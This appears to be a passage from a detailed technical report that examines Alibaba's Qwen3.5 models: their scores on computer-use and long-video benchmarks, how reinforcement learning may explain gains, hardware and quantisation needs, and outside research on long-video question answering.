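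Seven of the twelve scores for rival models are missing. Alibaba Cloud says only that such scores were unavailable or not applicable. The gaps matter most for phones, because there are no rival scores on AndroidWorld. Alibaba's claim that Qwen3.5 can operate a smartphone therefore rests on a score of 66.8 per cent and a comparison with its own previous model. Qwen3.5 scored 3.1 points higher than that model, a difference of about four tasks out of 116, which is too small to show that it is better on phones.

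Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest OSWorld-Verified score in the table but located 45.7 per cent of the elements on ScreenSpot-Pro, about 20 percentage points below Qwen3.5. A model can evidently be good at desktop tasks without being especially good at finding tiny icons in professional software.

Alibaba's February claim was more modest and better supported than a similar one it had made for its previous model. In the launch post for that model, *Qwen3-VL*, Alibaba Cloud advertised "top global performance" on tests such as OSWorld. XLANG Lab had already measured 43.9 per cent for Claude 4 Sonnet in July 2025, while Alibaba now lists 38.1 per cent for Qwen3-VL.

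The notes below Alibaba's table don't describe how it ran the agent tests, including the harness, the step limit and the number of runs, all of which can affect the result. OpenAI's o3 improved its score from 9.1 to 23.0 per cent when XLANG Lab gave it a larger step limit. If Alibaba tested its two models with different settings, that might explain part of the gain on OSWorld-Verified.

### Where the desktop gain came from

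From Qwen3-VL to Qwen3.5, the desktop score rose by 24.1 points, or about 87 tasks, while the grounding score rose by only 3.6 points. This suggests that Qwen3.5 improved mainly at skills other than finding where to click, such as planning, keeping track of progress and recovering from mistakes.

A rough calculation supports that reading. Suppose every desktop task takes 14 steps, about the average that Lu and colleagues report for Qwen-CUA, and that a single wrong step ruins it. If *e* is the chance of an error at each step, then

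$$\text{success rate} = (1-e)^{14}$$

A success rate of 38.1 per cent implies an error rate of 6.7 per cent per step, and a success rate of 62.2 per cent implies 3.3 per cent, so errors per step would have had to halve. Errors on ScreenSpot-Pro fell by only about a tenth, from 38.0 to 34.4 per cent. If errors per step had fallen by the same proportion, the desktop score would have risen to only about 42 per cent.

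The calculation is crude, since agents can undo many mistakes and some tasks are much longer than others. ScreenSpot-Pro may also be a poor guide to ordinary desktop work, because most of its targets are smaller than the common buttons in office programs. Qwen3.5 could have become much better at clicking those buttons without improving much on the hardest icons.

*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) examines runs by several small models, including Qwen3-VL-8B. Qwen3-VL-8B's failed runs were about 2.5 times as long as its successful ones. The small models often repeated an action that had no effect or went back and forth between two screens. In other failures, an agent opened the wrong page or changed the wrong setting, carried on with sensible-looking steps and then declared the task complete. If the agent was already clicking where it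 intended, better grounding would do little to prevent either problem.

The main problem with this explanation is that the AndroidWorld score rose by only 3.1 points. AndroidWorld also tests whole tasks, so a general improvement in multi-step behaviour should have raised the score more. Qwen3-VL was already much better on phones than on desktops, which may have left fewer easy gains. Or Alibaba may have added far more desktop than phone material to the training data, in which case Qwen3.5 learned a good deal about desktop programs and less about persistence in general.

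The impossible tasks could account for another part of the gain. If Qwen3-VL attempted all of them and Qwen3.5 recognised them all, that alone would add about 9 points. A breakdown by application, with the impossible tasks counted separately, would help explain the gain, but Alibaba published only the totals.

### Alibaba's explanation: reinforcement learning

Alibaba Cloud credits most of the later gains to reinforcement learning on nearly every kind of task and environment the team could think of. The team says it tried to make the environments harder and more general, and did not tune them for particular tests. This training would fit a gain in multi-step behaviour, because reinforcement learning rewards an agent for the final result, which encourages it to notice and fix its own mistakes.

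The published evidence doesn't cover operating screens, however. A chart in the launch post shows general agent ability improving as the number of training environments increases. It averages Qwen3.5's rank among other models on five tests of planning and using software tools, none of which involves operating a screen by sight. Rankings also don't show the size of a gain, since a model can climb two places by improving one point or twenty.

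Alibaba is also unclear about the scale of the training. In the launch post, it writes only that the training system can accommodate millions of environments. On the model card, it writes that it scaled the training across "million-agent environments", which seems to describe what it did. "Million" could refer to different tasks, copies running at the same time or the total number of attempts.

Lu and colleagues give much more detail about Qwen-CUA, and their method shows how such training can work. The model attempts the same task 16 times, always from the same starting state, and a script gives each attempt a reward *r* between 0 and 1. The training software then compares every attempt with the rest of its group:

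$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \delta}$$

Here $A_i$ is the advantage of attempt *i*, $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then makes everything the model wrote in the successful attempts more likely and everything in the failed ones less likely.

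The method doesn't identify which step caused a failure. A failed attempt with 13 good steps and one bad one gets a negative advantage at every step. Over many attempts this tends to even out, because the good steps also appear in successful runs. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The team therefore had the model attempt each candidate task eight times beforehand and kept those it solved at least once but not every time.

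Qwen-CUA's developers built about 40,000 tasks that a script can check. Each of the 1,000 training updates used 128 tasks and up to 2,048 attempts, so the whole run could include about two million attempts. The run took about five days on 512 graphics processors, with no more than 2,000 environments active at once. Alibaba hasn't published comparable figures for Qwen3.5 or said whether it used the same method.

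The August results call for some caution about Alibaba's explanation. On tasks held out from training, the last round of reinforcement learning raised Qwen-CUA's score from 0.734 to a peak of 0.770. The model already had most of its ability before that round, after learning from example runs. People had recorded some of these runs in everyday and professional software, and stronger models had generated others. XLANG Lab likewise concluded in July 2025 that the leading computer-use agents owed their success mainly to large collections of human demonstrations.

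The gain of 0.036 probably understates what reinforcement learning contributed, because the models that generated the examples may have been trained with it too. Qwen-CUA also went through several rounds of training, and the figure covers only the last round. Still, a large part of Qwen3.5's desktop gain could have come from better demonstrations. Alibaba could test its explanation by publishing Qwen3.5's OSWorld-Verified scores from just before and just after reinforcement learning.

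## February to April 2026: NVIDIA's hosted version and the smaller models

Few developers own a machine that can hold Qwen3.5's 794 gigabytes of weights. By the end of February, the rest could try the family's abilities in understanding video and operating apps by sight, either by sending requests to a hosted version or by using a smaller model.

### NVIDIA's announcement

On 27 February 2026, NVIDIA published a post for developers about Qwen3.5. NVIDIA wrote that the model "can understand and navigate user interfaces" and called this an improvement on earlier vision-language models. The company suggested using the model for coding, chat, complex searches and visual reasoning about phone and web interfaces.

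The post is mainly a guide to NVIDIA's services. Registered developers can use the model for free, in a browser or from their own software, on servers with NVIDIA's Blackwell processors. Companies that want to run it themselves can get it as a NIM container, which packages the model with the software needed to serve it. NVIDIA also offers NeMo, a set of tools for training the model further on a company's own data.

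NVIDIA gives no score for interface use in the post, describes no harness and doesn't mention video input. Its reference page for the hosted version lists results on OSWorld-Verified and the other agent tests, but Qwen had already published them. The page also repeats Qwen's advice on hour-scale video without stating which pixel budget NVIDIA's servers use. The announcement made the model easier to try but added no independent evidence that the model can operate a computer.

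The sample code sends one chat message with reasoning switched on and prints the reply. NVIDIA sets the temperature to 1, while Qwen recommends 0.6 for reasoning. A higher temperature makes the model pick less likely tokens more often. NVIDIA also limits the output to 16,384 tokens, half of what Qwen advises for most queries. Anyone who copies the sample to test the model should change both settings, especially for screen work, where one wrong digit in a coordinate can send a click to the other side of the screen.

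### What a developer still has to build

NVIDIA's sample can also include tools, which are descriptions of functions the model can call. If a developer defines a "click" tool, the model can generate a call to it, but NVIDIA's server only returns that call as text.

To get a working GUI agent, the developer still has to write or find:

- a harness, with a list of permitted actions and a step limit;
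- rules for which old screenshots and notes stay in the prompt;
- a separate test device or account;
- a way to get a person's approval for risky steps and to check the final result.

Qwen advises developers using Qwen3.5 to remove the model's reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation. If each screenshot arrives as a new user message, this also deletes the model's notes on its progress, such as "the sheet is renamed, now save the file", and the model has to work out from the screen what it has already done. A successor released in April, described in Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-27B*, has an option to preserve earlier reasoning, which the company recommended for agents.

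The sample agent in one example on the Qwen model card doesn't use the visual ability that NVIDIA advertises either. A user asks for help organising the desktop, and the agent uses a tool that gives it access to the files in the desktop folder, so it can do the job without a screenshot. This is usually a better way to sort files.

The missing harness also makes the published scores hard to reproduce. On the Hugging Face page of the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, users said their OSWorld-Verified result differed widely from the reported one. They had adapted the agent code for Qwen3-VL, paused three seconds after each action and stopped every task after 15 steps. They asked whether Qwen had used the same code and settings.

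The step limit could explain much of that gap. Qwen-CUA, the specialised model from August, needed about 14 steps on average, so a limit of 15 would probably cut off many of the longer tasks. The older agent code might also have misread some of the new model's actions. The users didn't publish their score with the question, so the size of the problem is unknown.

### Fine-tuning on medical images

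NVIDIA's *Fine-Tune Qwen3.5-VL* explains how to train the flagship further on MedPix-VQA, a collection of 20,500 examples that pair radiology images with questions and answers. About 17,400 of them are for training and the rest are for validation.

The recipe uses 32 machines with eight H100 processors each, 256 in all. Training takes far more memory than running a model because the software must also store corrections to each parameter and a record of recent changes. A common method needs about 16 bytes per parameter. For 397 billion parameters, that comes to 6.4 terabytes, or the memory of 80 H100s, not counting the memory needed to process the training data. Developers with less hardware can use LoRA instead.

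NVIDIA reports the result as a training loss curve. A falling curve would show that the model fits the training examples better, but not that it answers questions about new scans more accurately. A company could in principle use the same tools to train Qwen3.5 on screenshots of its own software, but the guide has no example of this, and the medical example doesn't indicate how well it would work.

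### What it takes to run the flagship

Qwen's sample commands for the flagship use eight graphics processors, but not every set of eight is large enough. Eight H100s with 80 gigabytes each have 640 gigabytes between them, too little for the download of 807 gigabytes. SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, lists these numbers of processors:

| Precision | Memory for weights | H100, 80 GB | H200, 141 GB | B200, 183 GB | B300, 275 GB |
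|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | About 800 GB | 16 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 8-bit | About 400 GB | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 4-bit | About 250 GB | – | – | 4 | 2 |

Using only 17 billion of the model's 397 billion parameters for each token reduces the computation but not the memory required. Each parameter used takes roughly one multiplication and one addition, so processing a token takes about 34 billion operations, compared with 794 billion if all the parameters were used.

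The memory can't shrink in the same way, because a single 1,920 by 1,080 screenshot is enough to bring almost all the experts into use. Its 2,042 tokens make 20,420 picks in every layer, or about 40 for each of the 512 experts. If the picks were random, the chance that a particular expert would get none is

$$\left(1-\frac{10}{512}\right)^{2042} \approx 3\times10^{-18}$$

The model doesn't pick experts at random, and it may rarely use some of them for images, but the server still can't leave most of them out of memory. It could keep some in slower memory and fetch them when needed, but responses would take longer. KTransformers, one of the programs on Qwen's list, splits the work between graphics processors and a computer's main processor.

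Quantisation also saves memory, by storing each parameter with fewer bits. Within a day of the release, Willison noted that the software company Unsloth offered versions from 462 gigabytes down to 94.2, the smallest at a nominal one bit per parameter. vLLM has since tested a 4-bit version from the chipmaker AMD that takes up 239 gigabytes and fits on a single processor with 288 gigabytes of memory. That leaves at most 49 gigabytes for everything else, including the attention cache, which needs about 8 for a full standard window.

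On that single processor, the model generated 119 tokens a second after a prompt of about 200 tokens and 117 after one of about 30,000. The hybrid layers should keep the drop this small, but the result also depends on the software. With the attention program that vLLM would have selected automatically, the speed fell from 116 to 19 tokens a second over the same range. The test's prompts were also far shorter than a two-hour film, which takes up about 219,000 tokens when sampled at one frame a second.

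Quantisation could also reduce accuracy, and NVIDIA checked for this only on text. NVIDIA's *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B-NVFP4* (2026) compares a 4-bit version with the 8-bit one on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and long documents. The largest drop was half a point, and several scores rose slightly. A 4-bit version could do well on these tests and still click a little less precisely, so anyone who plans to use one as a GUI agent should test it on screenshots first.

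### Smaller versions

Alibaba released Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Qwen3.5-27B on 24 February, eight days after the flagship. It followed them in early March with models of 9, 4, 2 and 0.8 billion parameters. According to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026), all of them accept images and have the same standard context window and open licence as the flagship.

The 122B-A10B and 35B-A3B are mixture-of-experts models like the flagship, with 10 billion and 3 billion active parameters respectively. The 27B and the smaller models are dense, so every token uses all their parameters. The 27B therefore does about 60 per cent more computation per token than the flagship, but its weights take up only about 54 gigabytes. Dell's copies of the Qwen model cards list a server with H200 processors for the flagship, while the card for the 27B also lists a desktop computer, the Pro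 Max with GB10.

Long videos reduce the memory savings from using a smaller model. The 27B has 16 full-attention layers, each with four sets of keys and values, compared with two in the flagship. Its attention cache grows by 65,536 bytes per token, more than twice the flagship's 30,720, and reaches about 17 gigabytes for a full standard window. The 4B's cache reaches about 8.6 gigabytes for a full window, slightly more than the model's weights.

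The 35B-A3B and the smallest models need less hardware. vLLM's *Qwen3.5-35B-A3B* includes a command for running that model on one processor, and the files Qwen published for the 9B total 19.3 gigabytes. A GUI agent on a local machine is also more private, because a hosted one sends every screenshot to another company, including any e-mails or bank details on the screen.

NVIDIA began hosting the 122B-A10B on 6 March, according to its *Qwen3.5-122B-A10B* (2026). It also packaged the 35B-A3B as a NIM container, but NVIDIA's *Qwen3.5-35B-A3B* (2026) now lists that container as no longer supported. A company that built a product on it would have to switch to other software or maintain the container itself.

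### How the scores change with size

The Qwen3.5 scores are Alibaba's own, and those for the 9B and 4B come from the 4B's model card. The last row shows an older model close in size to the 35B-A3B.

| Model | Video-MME, no subtitles | MLVU | LVBench | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-Verified | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 397B-A17B | 83.7 | 86.7 | 75.5 | 65.6 | 62.2 | 66.8 |
| 122B-A10B | 83.9 | 87.3 | 74.4 | 70.4 | 58.0 | 66.4 |
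| 35B-A3B | 82.5 | 85.6 | 71.4 | 68.6 | 54.5 | 71.1 |
| 27B | 82.8 | 85.9 | 73.6 | 70.3 | 56.2 | 64.2 |
| 9B | 78.4 | 84.4 | 70.0 | 65.2 | 41.8 | 57.8 |
| 4B | 76.9 | 82.8 | 66.4 | 60.3 | 35.6 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 73.3 | 78.9 | 59.2 | 60.5 | 30.6 | 55.0 |

The 27B model scores almost as well as the flagship on video. It trails by 0.9 points on Video-MME, 0.8 on MLVU and 1.9 on LVBench, where the gap is about 29 of 1,549 questions. The 9B model is 5.5 points behind on LVBench.

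Oddly, all three models from 24 February beat the flagship on ScreenSpot-Pro. The 27B's lead of 4.7 points amounts to about 74 of the 1,581 items, too many to be due to chance. Smaller networks probably aren't inherently better at finding buttons, since the 9B and 4B do worse than the 27B. Alibaba may have added grounding data for the later models or tested them with different settings, such as a higher image resolution, but it hasn't explained the difference.

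Success on desktop tasks depends much more on model size. The 9B finds almost as many elements on ScreenSpot-Pro as the flagship does, but its completion rate on OSWorld-Verified is 20.4 percentage points lower, a difference of about 74 tasks. The same rough 14-step calculation as before gives an error rate of 6.0 per cent per step for the 9B and 3.3 per cent for the flagship. Because both models come from the same generation, this comparison is better evidence than the one with Qwen3-VL that planning and recovery limit desktop agents more than grounding does.

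Most of that improvement comes between 9 and 27 billion parameters. The 27B scores 14.4 points higher than the 9B, while the flagship, with almost 15 times as many parameters as the 27B, scores only 6.0 points higher than the 27B. With about 360 tasks, chance typically moves a score by two or three points, so the order of the three middle models is uncertain. All three trail Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 61.4 in Qwen's comparison despite a ScreenSpot-Pro score of only 36.2.

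The number of stored parameters seems to matter more than the number used per token. The 35B-A3B uses a third as many parameters per token as the 9B, yet it scores 12.7 points higher on OSWorld-Verified and leads on the other five tests. It also comes within two points of the 27B, which uses nine times as many parameters per token. The 35B-A3B is therefore attractive for a GUI agent that has to call the model at every step, if the computer has enough memory.

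AndroidWorld shows no such pattern. The 35B-A3B has the highest score, but it leads the flagship by only about five tasks out of 116, which could be luck. Between generations, from Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the phone score rose by 16.1 points and the desktop score by 23.9. This suggests that Alibaba's new training helped on phones as well as desktops, which was unclear from the flagship's gain of only 3.1 points on phones.

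The Decoder's *Alibaba's open Qwen 3.5 takes aim at GPT-5 mini* treats the 35B-A3B's lead over a much larger predecessor as a sign that architecture, data quality and reinforcement learning matter more than raw size. The visual scores support this, as the 35B-A3B beats the largest of the earlier Qwen3-VL models, with 235 billion parameters, on all six tests in the table. Because Alibaba changed all three factors, the scores don't show which mattered most.

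Larger models still do better on factual knowledge. On SimpleVQA, which tests factual questions about images, the flagship scores 67.1, the 27B 56.0, the 9B 51.2 and the 4B 43.4. A small model might therefore follow a football match nearly as well as the flagship but fail to recognise the stadium. Small models can also lose some of their cost advantage by generating more text. Artificial Analysis found that the 9B and 4B each produced more than 200 million tokens on its tests. In a GUI agent, the user has to wait for that reasoning before every click.

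By April, Alibaba had a 27-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.6-27B, that beat the February flagship at programming. Alibaba Cloud reports that it scored 77.2 against the flagship's 76.2 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, and 59.3 against 52.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line tasks. The Terminal-Bench gap is large enough to matter to someone choosing a coding agent, but the test doesn't require a model to find anything on a screen.

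## March to November 2026: what outside work showed about long videos

By early December 2026, no independent researchers seem to have published a test of the flagship on two-hour videos. Most outside tests used the smaller Qwen3.5 models, which need far less hardware. Several of the most detailed studies of long video used the older Qwen3-VL.

### Choosing 128 frames well

In *Beyond Frame Selection*, Huang, Asano and Satoh (2026) tested the 4B, 9B and 27B models on Video-MME, without subtitles, and on LongVideoBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about web videos of up to an hour. The models received at most 128 frames at a time, which is one frame every 28 seconds for an hour-long video.

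With so few frames, it matters which ones the model gets. A question about the order of events needs frames from the whole video, while a question about the colour of someone's phone needs several frames from one moment. Huang and colleagues therefore built VideoRouter, which makes two selections and chooses between the resulting answers:

1. Software takes two frames a second and divides the video into nested segments, with the cuts where the picture changes.
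2. For the global view, it takes the most typical frame from each large segment, 32 to 64 frames in all.
3. For the local view, it scores every frame for similarity to the question. It keeps the short segments whose best frame reaches at least 95 per cent of the top score and takes 16 frames from each.
4. The model answers once from each view, then grades from 0 to 2 how well the frames support each answer.
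5. If only one answer gets a 2, VideoRouter uses it. It also accepts an answer that both views share, if both have the same grade above 0. Otherwise the model answers again with both sets of frames.

The percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | Video-MME, global | Video-MME, local | Video-MME, routed | LongVideoBench, global | LongVideoBench, local | LongVideoBench, routed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
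| 4B | 64.6 | 60.7 | 67.5 | 56.3 | 58.9 | 63.1 |
| 9B | 68.5 | 63.0 | 71.3 | 63.5 | 62.7 | 68.6 |
| 27B | 72.8 | 67.3 | 75.0 | 65.7 | 64.6 | 70.6 |

Routing beat the better single view every time, by 2 to 3 points on Video-MME and 4 to 5 on LongVideoBench. Huang and colleagues give no Qwen3.5 score for plain, evenly spaced frames, so the table doesn't show how much VideoRouter improves on ordinary use. They do give one for LLaVA-Video-7B, another open model, whose score VideoRouter raised from 60.4 to 64.4 on Video-MME and from 56.7 to 63.6 on LongVideoBench.

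Alibaba reports a Video-MME score of 82.8 for the 27B, also without subtitles, which is 7.8 points higher than VideoRouter's. Alibaba probably used far more frames, since its frame limit for Qwen3-VL was 16 times Huang and colleagues' limit. With enough memory, adding frames would probably raise the score more than choosing 128 of them cleverly.

### The same question in a longer video

*DramaVQA* (Huo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether length itself causes errors by asking the same questions about excerpts of different lengths from 12 television dramas. Longer videos usually come with different questions, which makes the effect of length hard to separate. Each question in *DramaVQA* is answered by only one passage in the whole series. The model gets 256 evenly spaced frames, whether the video is an eight-minute excerpt or a full 39-hour series. The subtitles are part of the picture,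 so the model can read only the lines that appear in the sampled frames.

These are the percentages of correct answers on a subset of about 1,000 questions:

| Average length | One frame every | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3-VL-32B | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 minutes | 1.8 seconds | 69.4 | 62.0 | 77.5 |
| 43 minutes | 10 seconds | 47.1 | 37.9 | 61.2 |
| 9.3 hours | 2.2 minutes | 35.7 | 26.4 | 43.9 |
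| 38.9 hours | 9.1 minutes | 34.4 | 24.9 | 37.1 |

Random guessing scored 16.2, and a Qwen3.5 model given only the question text scored 23.1. People scored 81.0 on the shortest excerpts. Qwen3.5-27B beat Qwen3-VL-32B at every length, even though only the older model used extended reasoning.

The two longest settings are a poor test of how well the model remembers what it has seen. Huo and colleagues wrote each question about a passage of roughly 72 seconds, and sampling one frame every 2.2 minutes often misses that passage. The 43-minute setting is a better test because about seven frames fall within the passage. The model still gets more than half of the questions wrong there.

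No setting comes close to two hours, but the 43-minute one allows a rough guess. With the default limit of 768 frames, a two-hour film has one frame every 9.4 seconds, almost the same spacing as in that setting. The 27B might therefore answer a little under half of such questions correctly, or fewer, since it would have to search three times as many frames for the passage.

*HIMMEL* (2026), a paper on encoding motion in long videos, reports a similar result for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on LongVideoBench. The model scored 82.0 per cent on clips of 8 to 15 seconds and 60.6 per cent on videos of 10 to 60 minutes. The questions differ between the two groups, so length may explain only part of the drop.

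A larger model may not solve the problem. In *Video-HolmesV2* (2026), the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B fell from about 70 per cent on the shorter videos to about 44 per cent on the longest. It led on short videos but did worse than smaller models on videos of several hours. Qwen3-VL is an older generation, but the result is a reason not to assume that the Qwen3.5 flagship would beat the 27B on a two-hour film.

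### The flagship on ten-minute videos

*Video-MME-v2* (2026) tested the flagship on 800 videos and 3,200 questions, each with eight options. With extended reasoning on, the model scored 39.1, the best result for an open model. Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.4 and human experts 90.7. The videos average 10.4 minutes and 99 per cent are under 20 minutes, so the results are little evidence for or against Alibaba's two-hour claim.

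The flagship answered more than 39.1 per cent of the questions correctly, because the test scores questions in groups of four. In groups about a single skill, a model with *N* correct answers earns

$$S = \left(\frac{N}{4}\right)^2$$

so three correct answers earn 0.56 instead of 0.75. Other groups follow a chain of reasoning, for example from the clues that a character's death was faked to the reason for faking it. In those groups, a model gets no credit for anything after its first mistake. This scoring penalises lucky guesses, and it makes the result impossible to compare directly with the 83.7 that Alibaba reports on the original Video-MME.

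### Counting and listing

Suppose the user with the football match asks how many yellow cards the referee showed. The model has to find and count every card without counting replays. *Diagnosing Long-Video Quantitative Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs via Enumeration and Counting* (Tsuchiya, Miyanishi and colleagues, March 2026) tested this kind of question on 152 videos, all longer than 30 minutes and averaging 57 minutes. The models tested included Qwen3-VL but not Qwen3.5, and each received evenly spaced frames with their times and a transcript of the speech.

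Qwen3-VL-8B gave exactly the right number for 11.4 per cent of the counting questions and Qwen3-VL-32B for 14.3 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 22 models, got 23.7 per cent right, and people got 83.0 per cent. On questions that asked for a list, the two Qwen models scored 19.5 and 16.0 and people scored 78.6 on F1, a measure that falls when a list omits items or includes wrong ones.

The errors seem to come mainly from failing to find the evidence, not from adding it up. A typical question depends on three or four short passages, with an average of nearly 14 minutes between the first and the last. Models that made better lists also tended to count better. When a question depended on many passages, several models' counting accuracy fell close to zero.

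Tsuchiya and colleagues tried two ways to improve counting. Telling GPT-4o to list the items before counting them raised its accuracy only from 20.0 to 21.2 per cent. Giving Qwen3-VL-8B somewhat more frames helped a little, but giving it many more made it worse. This weakens the case for adding frames, at least for counting with a small model. Qwen3.5 may count better than Qwen3-VL, since it scores higher on other tests, but these results can't confirm that.

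### Locating a moment

Tsuchiya and colleagues also asked each model when the evidence for its answer appeared. If *P* is the stretch of video the model names and *G* the correct stretch, the score is

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|P \cup G|}$$

If the cards came between minutes 20 and 80 and the model named minutes 20 to 35, the overlap would be 15 / 60 = 0.25. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 0.02 and Qwen3-VL-32B 0.05, while the best model reached 0.16. An answer without a valid time range counted as zero, so some of these failures may be formatting errors.

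Qwen3-VL-8B does much better on short videos. *InternVideo3* (Yan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists scores of 46.8 to 59.4 for it on three tests of locating moments in videos that mostly last a few minutes or less. Although the measures aren't identical, the contrast suggests that the model can recognise an event and identify when it happens, but has trouble finding it in a long recording.

The closest evidence on Qwen3.5 comes from *Moment-Video* (2026), which asks about very brief events. Qwen3.5-27B received eight frames a second, so coarse sampling was less of a problem than in the drama test. It still got no questions right on videos of three minutes or more. Gemini 3.1 Pro and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro each scored 4.76 per cent, which would be one correct answer out of 21. With so few questions, this is only weak evidence that brief events are hard to find in longer videos.

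### Questions that need no video

A model can sometimes answer a question about a video from the question's wording or from general knowledge. If the question is why a man in a crime drama burned a letter, "to destroy evidence" is a good guess. Such questions make a model look better at understanding videos than it is.

While building their test, Huo and colleagues measured how many questions could be answered without the video. After people had checked and corrected the questions, three strong language models tried to answer them from the text alone. The researchers kept only the questions that all three got wrong, which cut the average number per passage from 18.8 to 5.4. This means that at least one model was right on about 71 per cent of the questions. If all three had guessed independently, at least one would have been right on about 41 per cent, so clues in the text probably explain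 much of the difference.

Older tests without such strict filtering may therefore overstate how much a model gets from the pictures. The filtering also makes the drama scores look low, because it removes the questions that are easiest for any model.

*Video-MME-v2* compares models with extended reasoning on and off. Reasoning improved results when the models had subtitles, but sometimes worsened them when the models had only the pictures. For a silent recording, it therefore makes sense to try Qwen3.5 both with and without reasoning.

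### Searching a video with tools

A model can look at a video coarsely and then request a closer view of the promising parts, instead of reading the whole video at once. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B, not Qwen3.5, to do this in *Searching Videos as Trees*, using four actions: zoom in, zoom out, move to a neighbouring segment, and answer.

Suppose the question is which substitute came on just before the equaliser in a match. The software divides the video into three to eight segments at the largest visual changes. The model receives up to 64 frames from the whole match, with a short caption for each segment, and zooms in on a segment that seems to show a goal. If the score there is 1–0, it has found the wrong goal, so it zooms out, moves to the next segment and zooms in again. Once it finds the substitution, it gives the player's name and the time. To keep the input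 small, the software supplies frames only for the current segment, along with the captions and a log of earlier moves.

To teach the model to recover from mistakes, Zhang and colleagues generated 5,966 example searches, some with deliberate wrong turns. They trained the model on the recoveries but not on the wrong turns, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and accurate times. The trained model backtracked in about 60 per cent of its searches.

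On CG-Bench, which requires both an answer and its location in the video, the average overlap was 16.8 per cent, compared with 4.3 per cent for the best earlier agent of this kind, which could only crop the video. Accuracy rose from 26.1 to 36.4 per cent. This is a clear improvement over other search agents, though the times are still often wrong. VideoRouter's 6.9-point gain on LongVideoBench with LLaVA-Video-7B is a better guide to the improvement over direct input.

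Searching makes most sense when the answer lies in a few seconds of a long recording. It makes less sense when the question concerns the whole video or the user wants a quick reply. *From Content to Knowledge* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the wait for Deep Video Discovery, a leading search agent, at two to four minutes per question.

The best argument for direct input is that better models may make some of these tools unnecessary. Deep Video Discovery, which uses OpenAI's o3 model, scored 74.2 on LVBench. Alibaba reports 73.6 for Qwen3.5-27B without such tools.

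Yan and colleagues also argue that a system that discards frames may lose evidence it needs later. They kept every visual token in a model based on Qwen3-VL-8B and compressed its attention cache by about half. On one processor, their version could handle an input of 512,000 tokens, while the original ran out of memory at that length. Their version was more accurate than the original on most long-video tests, but it scored lower on LVBench, at 55.7 compared with 58.0.

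### Storing a video in a compact memory

Guan and colleagues store the content of a video in a small LoRA adapter, a set of extra parameters trained for that video alone. AI models write descriptions of clips of many lengths, along with questions and answers about them, and the researchers train the adapter on this text. With the adapter, the model can then answer questions about the video without receiving any frames.

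The descriptions may leave out visual details that nobody thought to mention. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Internalization via Test-Time Training for Long-Video Understanding*, address this by running the model on a question twice, with the relevant clip and without it. The difference between the network's internal values,

$$\Delta H = H_{\text{clip and question}} - H_{\text{question}}$$

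captures what the clip changed. They then train the adapter to produce the same change from the question alone. With Qwen3-VL-8B, this raised the LVBench score by 6.8 points over a version of Guan and colleagues' method trained on the same text.

The main advantage is speed. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, Qwen3-VL-8B with direct input took 31 seconds per question, while Guan and colleagues' method took about a quarter of a second with an 8-billion-parameter model. The stored version was less accurate, scoring 39.5 on LVBench against 45.6 for direct input. A 14-billion-parameter version scored 48.8 overall and 48.6 on videos longer than an hour, so its accuracy hardly depended on length. Direct input with the 8B model fell to 42.1 on those videos.

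This approach suits a lecture or meeting that many people will ask questions about. Training an adapter to answer a single question about a film is a waste of time. Nobody seems to have tried either version with Qwen3.5.

Zhao and colleagues measured 45.6 for Qwen3-VL-8B with direct input of at most 768 frames, the same as the default limit. Yan and colleagues list 58.0 for the same model on the same test. Other settings may have differed too, but the gap of more than 12 points supports the suspicion that users with default settings will not get the published scores.

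### Qwen3.5-Omni adds sound

In April, Alibaba itself addressed the missing soundtrack with Qwen3.5-Omni, which accepts text, images, video and audio and can reply in speech. Its audio encoder turns every 160 milliseconds of sound into one token. The model receives sound and pictures interleaved in time order, so in the football match, the commentator's shout would sit next to the frames of the goal. Written time labels appear before the groups of frames and at random intervals in the audio. A part of the network called the Thinker writes the answer, and another called the Talker turns it into speech.

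The context window is 262,144 tokens, as in the standard Qwen3.5. According to the Qwen team's technical report, it can hold more than 10 hours of audio, which is consistent with its size, since 10 hours takes 225,000 tokens. The team also reports that it can hold more than 400 seconds of 720p video (1,280 by 720 pixels) with sound, at one frame a second. That is far short of two hours, but smaller frames leave room for a longer video. The soundtrack of a two-hour film would take up 45,000 tokens, so the frames would have to be smaller than for a silent film of the same length.

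The Qwen team compares the larger version, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, with Qwen3.5-Plus-Instruct, which has no audio input. These are the results on video without sound:

| Test | Qwen3.5-Plus-Instruct | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Video-MME, no subtitles | 81.0 | 81.9 |
| MLVU | 85.1 | 86.8 |
| LVBench | 68.6 | 71.2 |

Omni was ahead on these and on three other video tests. The Qwen team suggests that training on sound and pictures together improved Omni's understanding of video. But Omni was trained on an additional 430 billion tokens of video, with and without sound, which could explain the gain equally well. Its LVBench score is still below the 75.5 that Alibaba reported for Qwen3.5 in February.

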